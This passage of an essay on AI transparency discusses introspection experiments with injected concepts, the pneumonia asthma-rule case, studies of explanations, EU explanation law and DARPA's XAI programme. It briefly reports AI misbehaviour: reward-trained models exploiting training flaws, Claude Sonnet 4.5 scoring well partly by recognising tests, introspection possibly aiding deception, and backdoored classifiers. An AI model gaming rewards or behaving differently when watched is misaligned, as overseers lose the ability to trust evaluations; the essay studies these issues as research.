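2. They tell the model that they may inject a thought into its activations, and ask whether it notices one.
3. In some trials, they add the direction to the activations h in one layer, so that these become h + s·v, where s sets the strength. In control trials, they add nothing.
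4. They check whether the model reports an injection and names the right concept.

In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported this before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used a suitable layer and strength, and other models succeeded less often.

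A success rate of 20% is remarkable, because a model could hardly guess the right concept that often by luck. But the best models still failed four times out of five under favourable conditions. Even when a model names the right concept, it may invent the rest of its description. For example, Opus 4.1 called the thought "overly intense", which nobody could verify.

Another experiment tested whether models can distinguish words they intended to say from words they didn't. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it. The model normally said the word was an accident, but if they had also injected the "bread" direction into its activations before that point, it said the word was intentional. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier internal state, as introspection requires. However, the researchers had planted the intention it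 claimed, so a report can depend on an internal state and still mislead.

Lindsey found that the most capable models generally did best on his tests of introspection, so self-reports may improve as systems become stronger. But he warns that better introspection might also help a model deceive people. The models he tested could partly control their activations when he asked them to think, or not to think, about a word while writing an unrelated sentence.

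### Replications and trained introspection

Later experiments partly confirm these results. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, report that models detected injections at a moderate rate across varied prompts and never reported one that was not there. The lack of false alarms matters because a model that often claims to notice injected thoughts would sometimes be right by accident. Detection was strongest when a model played the assistant character that developers create after the word-prediction stage of training, so the ability seems to depend largely on this later training.

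Naming the concept has proved harder to replicate. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with large open models. These models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify it. Their guesses tended to be common, concrete things, such as an apple. For someone overseeing an AI system, a report like this might justify a closer look, but it would not explain what had happened.

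When a small model reports detecting an injected thought, it may not be introspecting. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes a control in which researchers inject a concept and then ask questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. If the injection makes the model more likely to say yes to these questions too, then a yes to "Do you detect an injected thought?" is not evidence of introspection. The yes/no test proved unreliable in small models for this reason. Models as large as Claude Opus 4 may not have this problem, and a general tendency to say yes could not explain how Opus named the right concept.

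*Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a model with only 7 billion weights to report injected concepts. The model could also report some concepts that were not used in the training, such as "volcano". This kind of introspection therefore does not require a very large model, and developers could perhaps build it in.

There are two reasons to be cautious about training models to detect injections. First, Macar and colleagues point to evidence that models trained this way became worse at refusing requests, which they connect with a tension they observed between introspection and refusal. Second, an injected direction is an artificial signal that researchers add at a strength they choose. A model could learn to recognize such signals very well and still describe the schoolbook method when asked how it added 36 and 59. To show that the training improves explanations, researchers would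 have to compare a model's reports with its ordinary processing, as Lindsey and colleagues did with addition.

### Comparison with people

People also give confident explanations that do not match the causes of their behaviour. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of several pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers tended to prefer the one on the far right. When asked why, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it could have affected their choice.

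Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by applying common beliefs about what usually causes such behaviour. As evidence, they pointed out that outsiders who only hear about a situation tend to give the same explanations as the people in it. A shopper who praises the knit of the stockings, like a model that describes carrying the 1, gives the reason that normally goes with such an answer.

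They thought that people can often report the contents of their thoughts, such as what they are paying attention to, but not the processes that lead to their judgments. The experiments on Claude fit this distinction quite well. Opus 4.1 could sometimes name a concept present in its activations, but Claude 3.5 Haiku could not describe how it combined two numbers. Little can be concluded from the resemblance, since the two results come from different models and nobody has shown that these abilities work as they do in people.

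Courts, hospitals and companies rely on people's explanations even though these are sometimes wrong, so occasional errors don't by themselves make an AI system's explanations worthless. But people can check a colleague's reasons against long experience of how people behave, and they have much less experience of AI systems. A model trained on human writing will also tend to give reasons that sound familiar even when its method is unfamiliar.

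Researchers can, however, test a model's explanations more thoroughly than a person's. Nisbett and Wilson could not ask the same shopper to choose again with no memory of the first choice. Researchers can put a question to the same model thousands of times, with and without a hint, and can alter a single internal feature to see whether the answer changes. They can then learn which subjects its explanations are accurate on. They would need to repeat these tests for each new model, as the differences between Sol and Astra show.

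## Whether people need to understand the systems they rely on

Even an explanation that passes every test of accuracy is worth producing only if people need it. Premise 2 of the 2015 argument was that people's ability to understand and check AI systems' reasoning might become more important as those systems play a larger role in society. But people already rely on many things they don't understand, such as aspirin and aircraft, so the premise depends on what understanding adds beyond a good record of results.

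### What understanding is for

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Its engineers want to find errors. Its doctors want to know whether the model gets the right answers for the wrong reasons, because such a model may fail on next year's patients. A patient sent home wants grounds to contest the decision. If she dies, a court has to work out whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor was responsible.

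People may need very little information to contest a decision. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) reproduces sample explanations for a car insurance model. In one, a driver learns that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if 10% or less of her driving had been at night. She can check this against her own records and dispute it without knowing anything about the model's weights.

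An error that nobody suspects is much harder to find than a suspected one, because the investigator doesn't know where to look. Responsibility also depends on what people could have known, so a hospital that had a dangerous rule in plain view seems more blameworthy than one whose model nobody could read. This gives institutions a perverse reason to prefer opaque models, unless the law also holds them responsible for using a model they could not check.

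### The asthma rule

The pneumonia model mentioned earlier, which rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, is a well-known example of a model with a hidden fault. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how a large research project in the mid-1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home.

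Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted facts about the patient. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

Another model learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked the project's doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics probably noticed breathing trouble early and sought help sooner, and they also received more aggressive treatment,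 often in intensive care.

Testing the model on more patients would not have exposed the problem. Suppose pneumonia kills 5% of asthmatics who get intensive care, 20% of those who don't, and 11% of all patients. (Only the last figure is close to the real data.) If nearly all asthmatics in the records got intensive care, about 5% of them died in both the training and test data, so a model that predicts 5% is correct on both. But if a hospital trusts the prediction and sends asthmatics home, 20% of them will die. The prediction fails only when people act on it, so testing on past patients can't detect the failure.

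The team assumed that the neural networks had learned that asthma lowers risk, and it knew several ways to correct this. It still rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home too. The team used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could fix it by changing one weight.

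### What a readable model revealed

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact, plus contributions from a few pairs of facts:

score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + contributions from pairs

Each f is a curve that people can view on a graph, such as risk against age. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability of death. The baseline score of about −2.2 corresponds to 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the probability to about 14%. If asthma contributed −0.4 (an invented figure), an 86-year-old asthmatic's probability would be under 10%. A doctor who distrusts that contribution can set it to zero, which restores the 14% and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

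The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843. Caruana says it was about as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s on the same data. The model had again learned the asthma pattern, along with others that the original project had missed. A history of chest pain, chronic lung disease or heart disease appeared to protect patients, presumably because these patients, like those with asthma, got faster and more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve led the researchers to discover that the records showed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

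The example is a strong argument for readable models, but readability alone did not solve the problem. The researchers questioned the asthma rule because it surprised even people without medical training, and they might have missed an equally dangerous rule that sounded sensible. The age curve shows how easily people find explanations for patterns. Risk jumps at about 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might change people's activity or insurance, but they also admit that such details could come from chance or other variables.

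One could also object that the model was not wrong, because it predicted who dies under current care, while the project needed predictions of who would die without that care. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future treatment would want the first kind of prediction. A careful statistician could have seen the mismatch before training any model. Every patient's outcome reflects treatment to some extent, so correcting the asthma term by hand doesn't make the model predict who would die without care. But the readable model identified which patients were in danger, which the statistician's warning would not have done.

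### Medicine without mechanisms

Critics of a general requirement for explanation often cite medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still use lithium to stabilize mood although its mechanism is uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would leave less cancer behind. Clinical trials later refuted this theory.

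These critics argue that patients' safety depends on careful testing, and that preferring readable models can kill people. If an opaque model finds 95 out of 100 tumours and a readable one finds 90, a hospital that chooses the readable model misses five more.

The comparison with drugs is fair, but it supports a demanding standard. Regulators approve a drug for a particular disease after trials in which patients take it. The pneumonia networks had only predicted what happened to past patients and had not been tested in treating new ones. The more careful critics accept this standard and would restrict each system to the tasks on which trials have shown it to work.

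That rule suits a program that looks for one disease in retinal scans. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because doctors can ask it about any disease and its developer may replace it within months. Old trials of aspirin still apply because the drug hasn't changed, but a trial of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's version.

The model's accuracy alone is also not quite the right measure if a doctor makes the final decision. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients or to get good decisions from doctor and machine together. If doctors could catch half of the readable model's ten misses and none of the opaque model's five, the two would be equally good in practice. Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations help people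 catch mistakes in this way.

### Checking from the outside

Another objection is that people can get what they need from understanding a system in other ways. An auditor can test whether a bank's model discriminates against women by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. A rejected applicant can learn what would have changed the outcome if someone queries the model with slightly different figures. A court assigning responsibility may mostly need records of who tested the system and who approved its use.

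This objection is stronger than the asthma story suggests. The team in the 1990s could have changed asthma from "no" to "yes" in a patient's record and checked whether the neural network's estimate fell. It could have repeated this test for each of the 46 facts in the record, and for all 1,035 pairs. The team might well have found the effects of asthma, chest pain and heart disease this way, without being able to interpret the network's weights.

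The method becomes less practical as the number of inputs grows. Caruana and colleagues also studied a model of hospital readmissions that used 3,956 facts about each patient, which form about 7.8 million pairs. A computer could test them all, but someone would have to decide which surprising results were mistakes. A language model doesn't have a fixed list of facts to switch on and off, because its input can be any text.

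Outside tests therefore work well for questions that people already know to ask, such as whether a bank treats women differently. They are a poor substitute for understanding a system when it has a fault that nobody has thought of. Interpretability research may also miss such faults, because it has so far explained only part of what language models do.

### Opaque people

People also rely on human judgment that nobody can inspect. Zerilli and colleagues think critics of AI overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They cite research in which prejudicial publicity affected judges and jurors to a similar degree. A judge may decide which outcome is fair and then search precedents for a justification. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. A loan officer may decide within seconds based on how well an applicant is dressed.

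Zerilli and colleagues also argue that a full account of the causes would usually be the wrong kind of explanation. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her friends want to hear that reason, and a list of her brain states would not help them. They want AI systems to explain decisions at the same level as Mary's reason, for example by reporting how much each factor counted. They think the required standard should depend on what is at stake in the decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

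Some psychological research suggests that people overestimate how well they understand one another. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people demand explanations from algorithms but not from judges, recruiters or doctors because they mistakenly believe they understand how humans decide (reported in Young, 2022).

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the argument in two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is doubtful, because someone who learns that judges are opaque could reasonably conclude that courts and AI systems should both be more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* goes further and defends a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

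Errors also spread more widely when many institutions use the same AI model. A patient who gets a bad decision from one doctor can ask another with different blind spots, but if 100 hospitals use the same model, a second opinion will repeat the mistake. Zerilli and colleagues reply to a similar point that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that a decision with wider effects calls for a higher standard, whether a person or a machine makes it. But they thereby concede premise 2, since an AI system whose role in society grows will make decisions with wider effects.

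Another of their arguments no longer holds up well. They wrote in 2018 that machines don't need incentives to behave well because they can't have incentives to behave poorly. Developers now train language models with rewards, and some of these models have learned to exploit flaws in how their training tasks assign rewards. A model, like a person, can learn a bad strategy because it is rewarded, but developers can't use fines or disgrace to correct the model.

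### Where a track record stops being a guide

All three objections recommend relying on results, which is good advice for many systems but fails under certain conditions. A spam filter, for example, makes millions of decisions under fairly stable conditions, users notice its mistakes, and each mistake does little harm. People can know that it works without understanding its reasoning.

A system's track record is limited to the conditions under which it was collected. The pneumonia models had an excellent record on patients whose treatment did not depend on the models, but hospitals would have made treatment depend on them by using them. People who know what a model's predictions depend on can sometimes foresee that it will fail under new conditions, even though no past result reveals this.

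Rare errors are also hard to rule out by testing. By the calculation used earlier for 300 test cases, even if none of 14,199 patients suffered a particular disaster, that would show only that its rate was below about 1 in 4,700. That rate may be acceptable for one hospital, but it would mean about 2,000 disasters a day for a system that makes 10 million decisions a day.

Wider use makes the record grow faster, which counts against premise 2 for common and minor errors. A widely used system soon makes enough decisions to reveal these errors, and its developer can then fix them. This doesn't help if the first failure is intolerable, as it might be for a system that controls a power grid.

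A track record is hardest to rely on when the system can tell that people are testing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on Anthropic's behavioural tests, described earlier, depended partly on recognizing that they were tests, so more tests of the same kind would have added to a misleading record. Researchers learned this by changing the model's activations. They needed to understand only a small part of the model's reasoning to correct the record.

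Premise 2 is therefore plausible for systems that encounter new conditions, can fail catastrophically, or can tell when they are being tested. It is much weaker for a lot of ordinary software, which can become more important without increasing the need to understand it.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Even where understanding would be valuable, people may not gain it from an explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a model.

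To isolate the effect of transparency, the researchers showed all participants with a model the same apartments and the same predicted prices. For some participants, the model used two facts about each apartment (its floor area and number of bathrooms), and for others it used eight. Half of each group could also see the model's weights. In the first experiment, participants saw ten ordinary apartments and then two strange ones. The stranger one had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's prediction for it was far too high because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom.

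Participants who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so transparency helped them understand it. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. On the three-bathroom apartment, participants who could see the weights corrected the model's mistake less than those who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave nearly the same results.

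The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with visible weights became better at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some participants received a note saying the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. The weights were a completely faithful account of the model, so unfaithful explanations can't be why people who saw them missed the problem.

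Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked whether explanations help a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. They noted that earlier studies had mostly used systems far more accurate than the participants. In one study, which involved telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, people were right 51% of the time, the system 87%, and the two together 75%. Explanations seemed to help because they brought people's accuracy closer to the system's, but the system was still more accurate alone.

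Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally good, so that both had something to contribute. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the system's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer. For the logic questions, a person wrote an argument of at most two sentences.

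On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People reached 89% when they saw the system's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. Even highlights chosen by a person did not help significantly, although participants tended to rate them as more useful.

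The overall result combines two opposite effects, because explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, which often helped when the answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. For example, if the system gets 42 out of 50 reviews right, and an explanation raises people's accuracy by 2 percentage points on those 42 but lowers it by 10 points on the other 8, they gain 0.84 correct answers and lose 0.8, so the total barely changes. On book reviews, however, explaining the system's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. The researchers suggest that its mistakes there were so obvious that participants learned to rely on it less.

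Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the system was unsure. As intended, this made people less likely to agree with the system in those cases. It did not significantly improve their final accuracy, perhaps because people can suspect that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

These experiments are several years old, and the participants were online workers who spent about 17 seconds on a typical review. A doctor with more time and expertise might do better. The explanations were also crude by current standards. A language model can now write a fluent argument for each case and answer follow-up questions, which might help a careful reader or just make wrong answers more convincing.

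The experiments also tested a different activity from the one that exposed the asthma rule. They gave people explanations of individual answers and asked them to decide quickly. In the asthma case, researchers and doctors studied a model before anyone used it, looked for rules that made no sense, and could change or reject it. The evidence for premise 2 is therefore stronger for specialists who inspect a system than for the much larger number of people who receive its explanations. A developer could easily provide those explanations without letting specialists inspect the system.

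### Legal rights to an explanation

European law mostly addresses people who want to contest a decision. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. Zerilli and colleagues note that an explicit right to an explanation of the decision reached appears only in a non-binding recital, and that the regulation does not specify whether an explanation must describe a system's internal workings.

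The Court of Justice of the European Union settled part of this question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough, but handing over a complex mathematical formula would not. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

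Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a further right to people seriously affected by a decision that relies on certain systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit. They can ask the organization that used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the older rule, this right applies even if the decision was not fully automated.

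Both rights could help a rejected borrower find out that the lender had used the wrong income. They would have done little for a patient with asthma who was sent home because the pneumonia model gave her a low risk score. The hospital could have truthfully told her that her asthma had lowered the score, but she would have needed a doctor to explain why that was a reason to worry.

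## Whether ordinary AI research would neglect transparency

A legal right to an explanation gives a bank a reason to pay for explanations, and the asthma story gives a hospital a reason to pay for a readable model. If customers and engineers want transparency enough, it will be developed without charitable grants. Premise 3 of the 2015 argument was that this might not happen, because researchers who work on making AI more capable may not prioritize transparency by default.

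Nobody can observe how much attention transparency would get without a special effort to promote it. The best available evidence is who funds research on understanding AI, what they hope to gain, and whether developers ever accept a less capable system in order to understand it better. Funding from a company that wants fewer faults in its product is much stronger evidence of what ordinary AI research would do than funding from people who fear losing control of AI.

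### What developers gain from understanding their models

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who had US military funding to build explanations for AI agents, found that many agents that seemed to perform very well were brittle and not amenable to explanation. A company selling such an agent would want to find these problems before its customers did.

Opacity also costs AI developers sales. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessment, where the law requires explainable decisions, which rules out opaque models. He adds that businesses avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because they cannot set firm limits on its mistakes. He writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in such industries, and that competitors who dislike the idea should invest in interpretability too.

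These incentives are much weaker elsewhere. David Gunning, who managed the US military's research programme on explanation, said in AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself* that a black box may be fine for many commercial applications, but that some government, military and medical users need to know how a system approached a decision. A company that recommends films loses little if nobody knows why it recommended a particular one.

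The market may also reward plausible explanations over faithful ones, since faithful ones cost more to produce and customers who want reassurance will often be satisfied with a plausible account. Some discoveries would even hurt the company that made them. Amodei thinks interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that autonomous AI is dangerous, and that such evidence might just barely make a slowdown possible. That evidence would greatly benefit society, but the company that found it might have to delay its best product.

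Developers have occasionally given up performance for transparency. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s rejected their most accurate models because nobody could read them, long before the 2015 argument. OpenAI says it limited the looping in GPT-6 Astra to keep the model's reasoning legible, although it still adopted a design that moves some reasoning out of the text. Two cases don't show that developers would generally make this trade, and the first involved a simple prediction task for which a readable alternative already existed.

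### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent far more on explanation than the 2015 grants provided. It formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme (XAI) in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a software toolkit associated with the programme. DARPA published the call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), on 10 August 2016.

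Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the programme's aim as AI systems that end users can understand and "appropriately" trust. Appropriate trust includes distrusting a system when it is wrong. Some teams developed new models and ways of presenting explanations, while others studied the psychology of explanation. The programme tested the results on systems that recommend things to analysts and on autonomous systems that explain their actions to an operator.

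DARPA's reasoning resembled premise 1. Defense One's *New project wants AI to explain itself* (2016) quotes the agency as saying that the problem of explainability is "to some extent, the result of AI's success". Early systems followed recognizable logic but didn't work well enough to justify their cost, and the methods that replaced them worked better but were harder to follow. But the agency's motive differed from the 2015 funder's. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) argues that developers, users and senior leaders need explanations to feel confident enough to deploy AI, and does not mention a loss of human control.

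That document and the next year's edition, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), give the programme's funding. The second column of figures is for the group of AI projects that included the programme.

| Fiscal year | XAI | Whole group | XAI's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | $11.1 million | $55.9 million | 20% |
| 2018 | $17.4 million | $69.2 million | 25% |
| 2019 | $18.8 million | $96.9 million | 19% |
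| 2020 (requested) | $26.1 million | $161.2 million | 16% |

The four figures add up to about $73 million, roughly ten times what the 37 winners of the Future of Life Institute's competition shared. Oregon State University said a single XAI grant gave eight professors $6.5 million, nearly as much as the competition's winners received in total. The professors planned to start with AI players of strategy games such as StarCraft that would explain their decisions to people. Alan Fern, who led the project, predicted that nobody would use the technology for critical applications without "some level of trust".

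### What DARPA's researchers found

Matt Turek, who managed the programme near its end, summarized the results in a 2021 slide presentation. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reports that 12,700 people took part in the user studies, about 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through online work platforms. His main conclusions were these:

- People prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions.
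- Explanations improve people's performance only if the task is hard enough for the explanation to help.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make people perform worse.
- People trust a system significantly more if they can also give it advice, such as a written rule for a self-driving car.

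The third conclusion is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, where explanations generally made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The difficulty of the task may account for some of the difference. The published experiments deserve more weight, because Turek's presentation gives no effect sizes and he is not a neutral judge of a programme he managed. The first and last conclusions are about preference and trust, which a persuasive but unfaithful explanation could also increase.

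Other results are better evidence of understanding. One team worked with GE Healthcare on a model that detects collapsed lungs in medical images, and explained the model's decisions to radiologists with carefully chosen examples. The radiologists could then predict the model's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. They had evidently learned something about the model, which helps in finding its faults even if it does not directly help with the diagnosis.

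Another team built a tool for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has tampered with so that they make a chosen mistake whenever a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, appears in the image. The tool generates altered images that suggest what the trigger might be, and a person tests the candidates. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated systems alone. The team also found that an attack can work without the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model.

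### Whether DARPA's programme counts against the premise

The programme shows that research on explanation can attract funding from people who aren't worried about advanced AI. It is weaker evidence against the footnote's claim, which was about research that focuses on capability. Inverse's *DARPA Has Decided it Wants to Actually Understand A.I* called XAI a sharp departure for an agency that had previously put effectiveness first. If ordinary projects had been producing the explanations the military wanted, DARPA would have had little reason to set up a separate programme.

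It is also unclear whether DARPA's XAI programme would have existed without the campaign of 2015. Open Philanthropy thought that XAI "may be related" to the interest and press around the grant competition, but had no specific information about a causal connection. The timing is consistent with one, since DARPA formulated the programme in the year of the grants. But the success of deep learning and the military's plans for autonomous systems would have made the problem obvious anyway. Open Philanthropy came to think that academics such as Stuart Russell might have somewhat more influence on calls for proposals from agencies like DARPA than it had expected.

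### How much of the effort goes to understanding

The best measure of neglect would compare the number of people who work on understanding AI with the number who work on making it more capable. DARPA's budget allows a rough comparison for one funder. Inside Defense reported that the agency asked for $409 million for AI research and development in fiscal 2020. Its request for XAI was about 6% of that. DARPA asked for another $25.6 million for Assured Autonomy, a programme that grew out of XAI, to develop safety guarantees for systems that learn. The programme's methods include formal verification and monitoring, so it was mostly an alternative to understanding how such systems reason.

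A military budget from 2020 is a poor guide to AI companies in 2026. As the head of Anthropic, Amodei was better placed to know about those companies, but his essay gives no staffing or budget figures for Anthropic or its rivals. He wrote that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had "some interpretability efforts" and should allocate more resources, and that interpretability gets less attention than the stream of new models. He also had a stake in the question, because Anthropic had made interpretability central to its strategy.

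Spending would in any case exaggerate the imbalance. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of hardware, while Amodei notes that researchers can study many parts of interpretability without much computing power. If a company spent $1 billion on a training run and $20 million on a team of interpretability researchers, the team would account for about 2% of the total, but might include a much larger share of the company's scientists. (The figures are invented.)

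A small share does not prove neglect either. Even the Future of Life Institute's competition, which existed to fund safety research, gave Veloso's transparency project less than 3% of its money. Critics such as Hendrycks and Hiscott think mechanistic interpretability already gets too much. Companies neglect transparency only if more work on it would achieve more than the work they fund instead, and researchers disagree about whether it would.

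Academic researchers might also work on transparency without being prompted. Amodei complains of cultural resistance to mechanistic interpretability in academia. He cites reports, which he does not claim to have confirmed, that a major machine-learning conference rejected a very popular workshop on the subject for reasons that seemed to be pretexts. But the workshop's popularity suggests that many researchers wanted to work on the subject.

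### Amodei's race

Amodei, who had advised the 2015 funder, restated premise 3 a decade later as a claim about speed. He wrote that AI as a whole was ahead of interpretability and advancing very quickly, so the two were in a race. Interpretability could therefore grow every year and still come too late.

His essay contains three dates:

- AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.
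- Anthropic's goal was that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.
- On its current trajectory, he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, which means between 2030 and 2035.

If the first and third forecasts were both right, the most powerful systems would arrive three to nine years before the tools to inspect them. Amodei wanted governments to restrict exports of AI chips to China, partly so that democratic countries could use some of their lead to let interpretability catch up. He thought effective controls could provide a lead of one or two years. By his dates, this would not close the gap unless powerful AI came later than he feared or interpretability reached Anthropic's more ambitious goal. He thought interpretability research would help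 even if it did not catch up in time, because each advance makes it somewhat easier to find problems.

Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Anthropic's later audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were real progress, but nobody has shown that any method reliably detects most problems. In October 2026, with a little over a year left, the goal for 2027 looked very difficult to meet.

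This supports the claim that understanding lags behind capability, but the lag may not be due to neglect. Interpretability might be a harder problem than increasing capability, in which case developers could give it high priority and still fall behind.

### What would have happened anyway

The companies that build the most capable models now employ interpretability teams, but this is weaker evidence against premise 3 than it looks, because people who already accepted something like the 2015 argument started much of this work. Amodei recalls that he and Chris Olah left OpenAI to start Anthropic and decided to make interpretability a central part of the company's direction. The work on Claude is therefore partly a result of concern about the problem, and cannot show what would have happened without that concern.

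Nobody knows how many people would work on interpretability by default, without safety arguments to persuade them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people work on it, 60 of them because of those arguments. The default could be higher than the remaining 40. Perhaps 15 of the 60 would have found the subject interesting anyway, and another 10 people would have entered a less crowded field. The default would then be 65 researchers, and the arguments would have added 35. The default could also be lower than 40, if some of the others joined only because the 60 had made the subject respectable.

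Even funders with inside information struggle to tell which projects would have happened without their money, and estimating an argument's effect on an entire field is much harder. In 2015, GiveWell thought it fairly likely that some of the projects in the competition would have found funding elsewhere, but it was far from sure whether most would have. Two years later, Open Philanthropy was still not completely confident which projects had depended on its grant.

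The history of transparency research helps somewhat with this question, because many of its ideas and techniques came from ordinary research. Amodei notes that people have tried to explain particular behaviours of neural networks for nearly as long as networks have existed. The basic idea of superposition appeared in a 2016 paper by Arora and colleagues and has roots in older mathematics. Sparse autoencoders are an existing technique from signal processing, and Anthropic found "in parallel with others" that they could extract features from language models. Amodei considers Olah unusual for seriously pursuing a comprehensive effort to understand everything a network does.

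Some work on transparency clearly owes nothing to the 2015 argument. MYCIN's creators built explanations into the program in the 1970s because they wanted doctors to accept it, and the pneumonia researchers worried about individual patients. Both groups wanted to understand a system with a specific job, so ordinary incentives would probably have produced methods for explaining decisions to users and finding faults in products. It is much less certain that they would have produced a sustained attempt to find hidden objectives in general-purpose models, because few customers ask for that and the benefits are spread across society.

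### Whether understanding speeds up capability

Research on transparency might also make AI more capable, which would be a drawback for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. DARPA's programme produced a clear example. A technique called Guided Zoom takes methods that were originally developed to explain an image classifier and uses them to correct it. It compares the evidence behind a new decision with the evidence that the classifier learned from in training. This helps most with categories that look very similar, such as variants of the same aircraft. Turek's presentation gives the accuracy of one network with and without it:

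| Images | Without Guided Zoom | With Guided Zoom | Reduction in errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | 15% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | 11% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | 11% |

These are useful gains on narrow tasks, but they don't show that interpretability has sped up the development of the most capable language models. The effect on deployment may be larger. If interpretability removes the legal obstacle to using AI for mortgages, as Amodei hopes, it will expand AI's role in society, which by premise 2 would make understanding AI systems more important.

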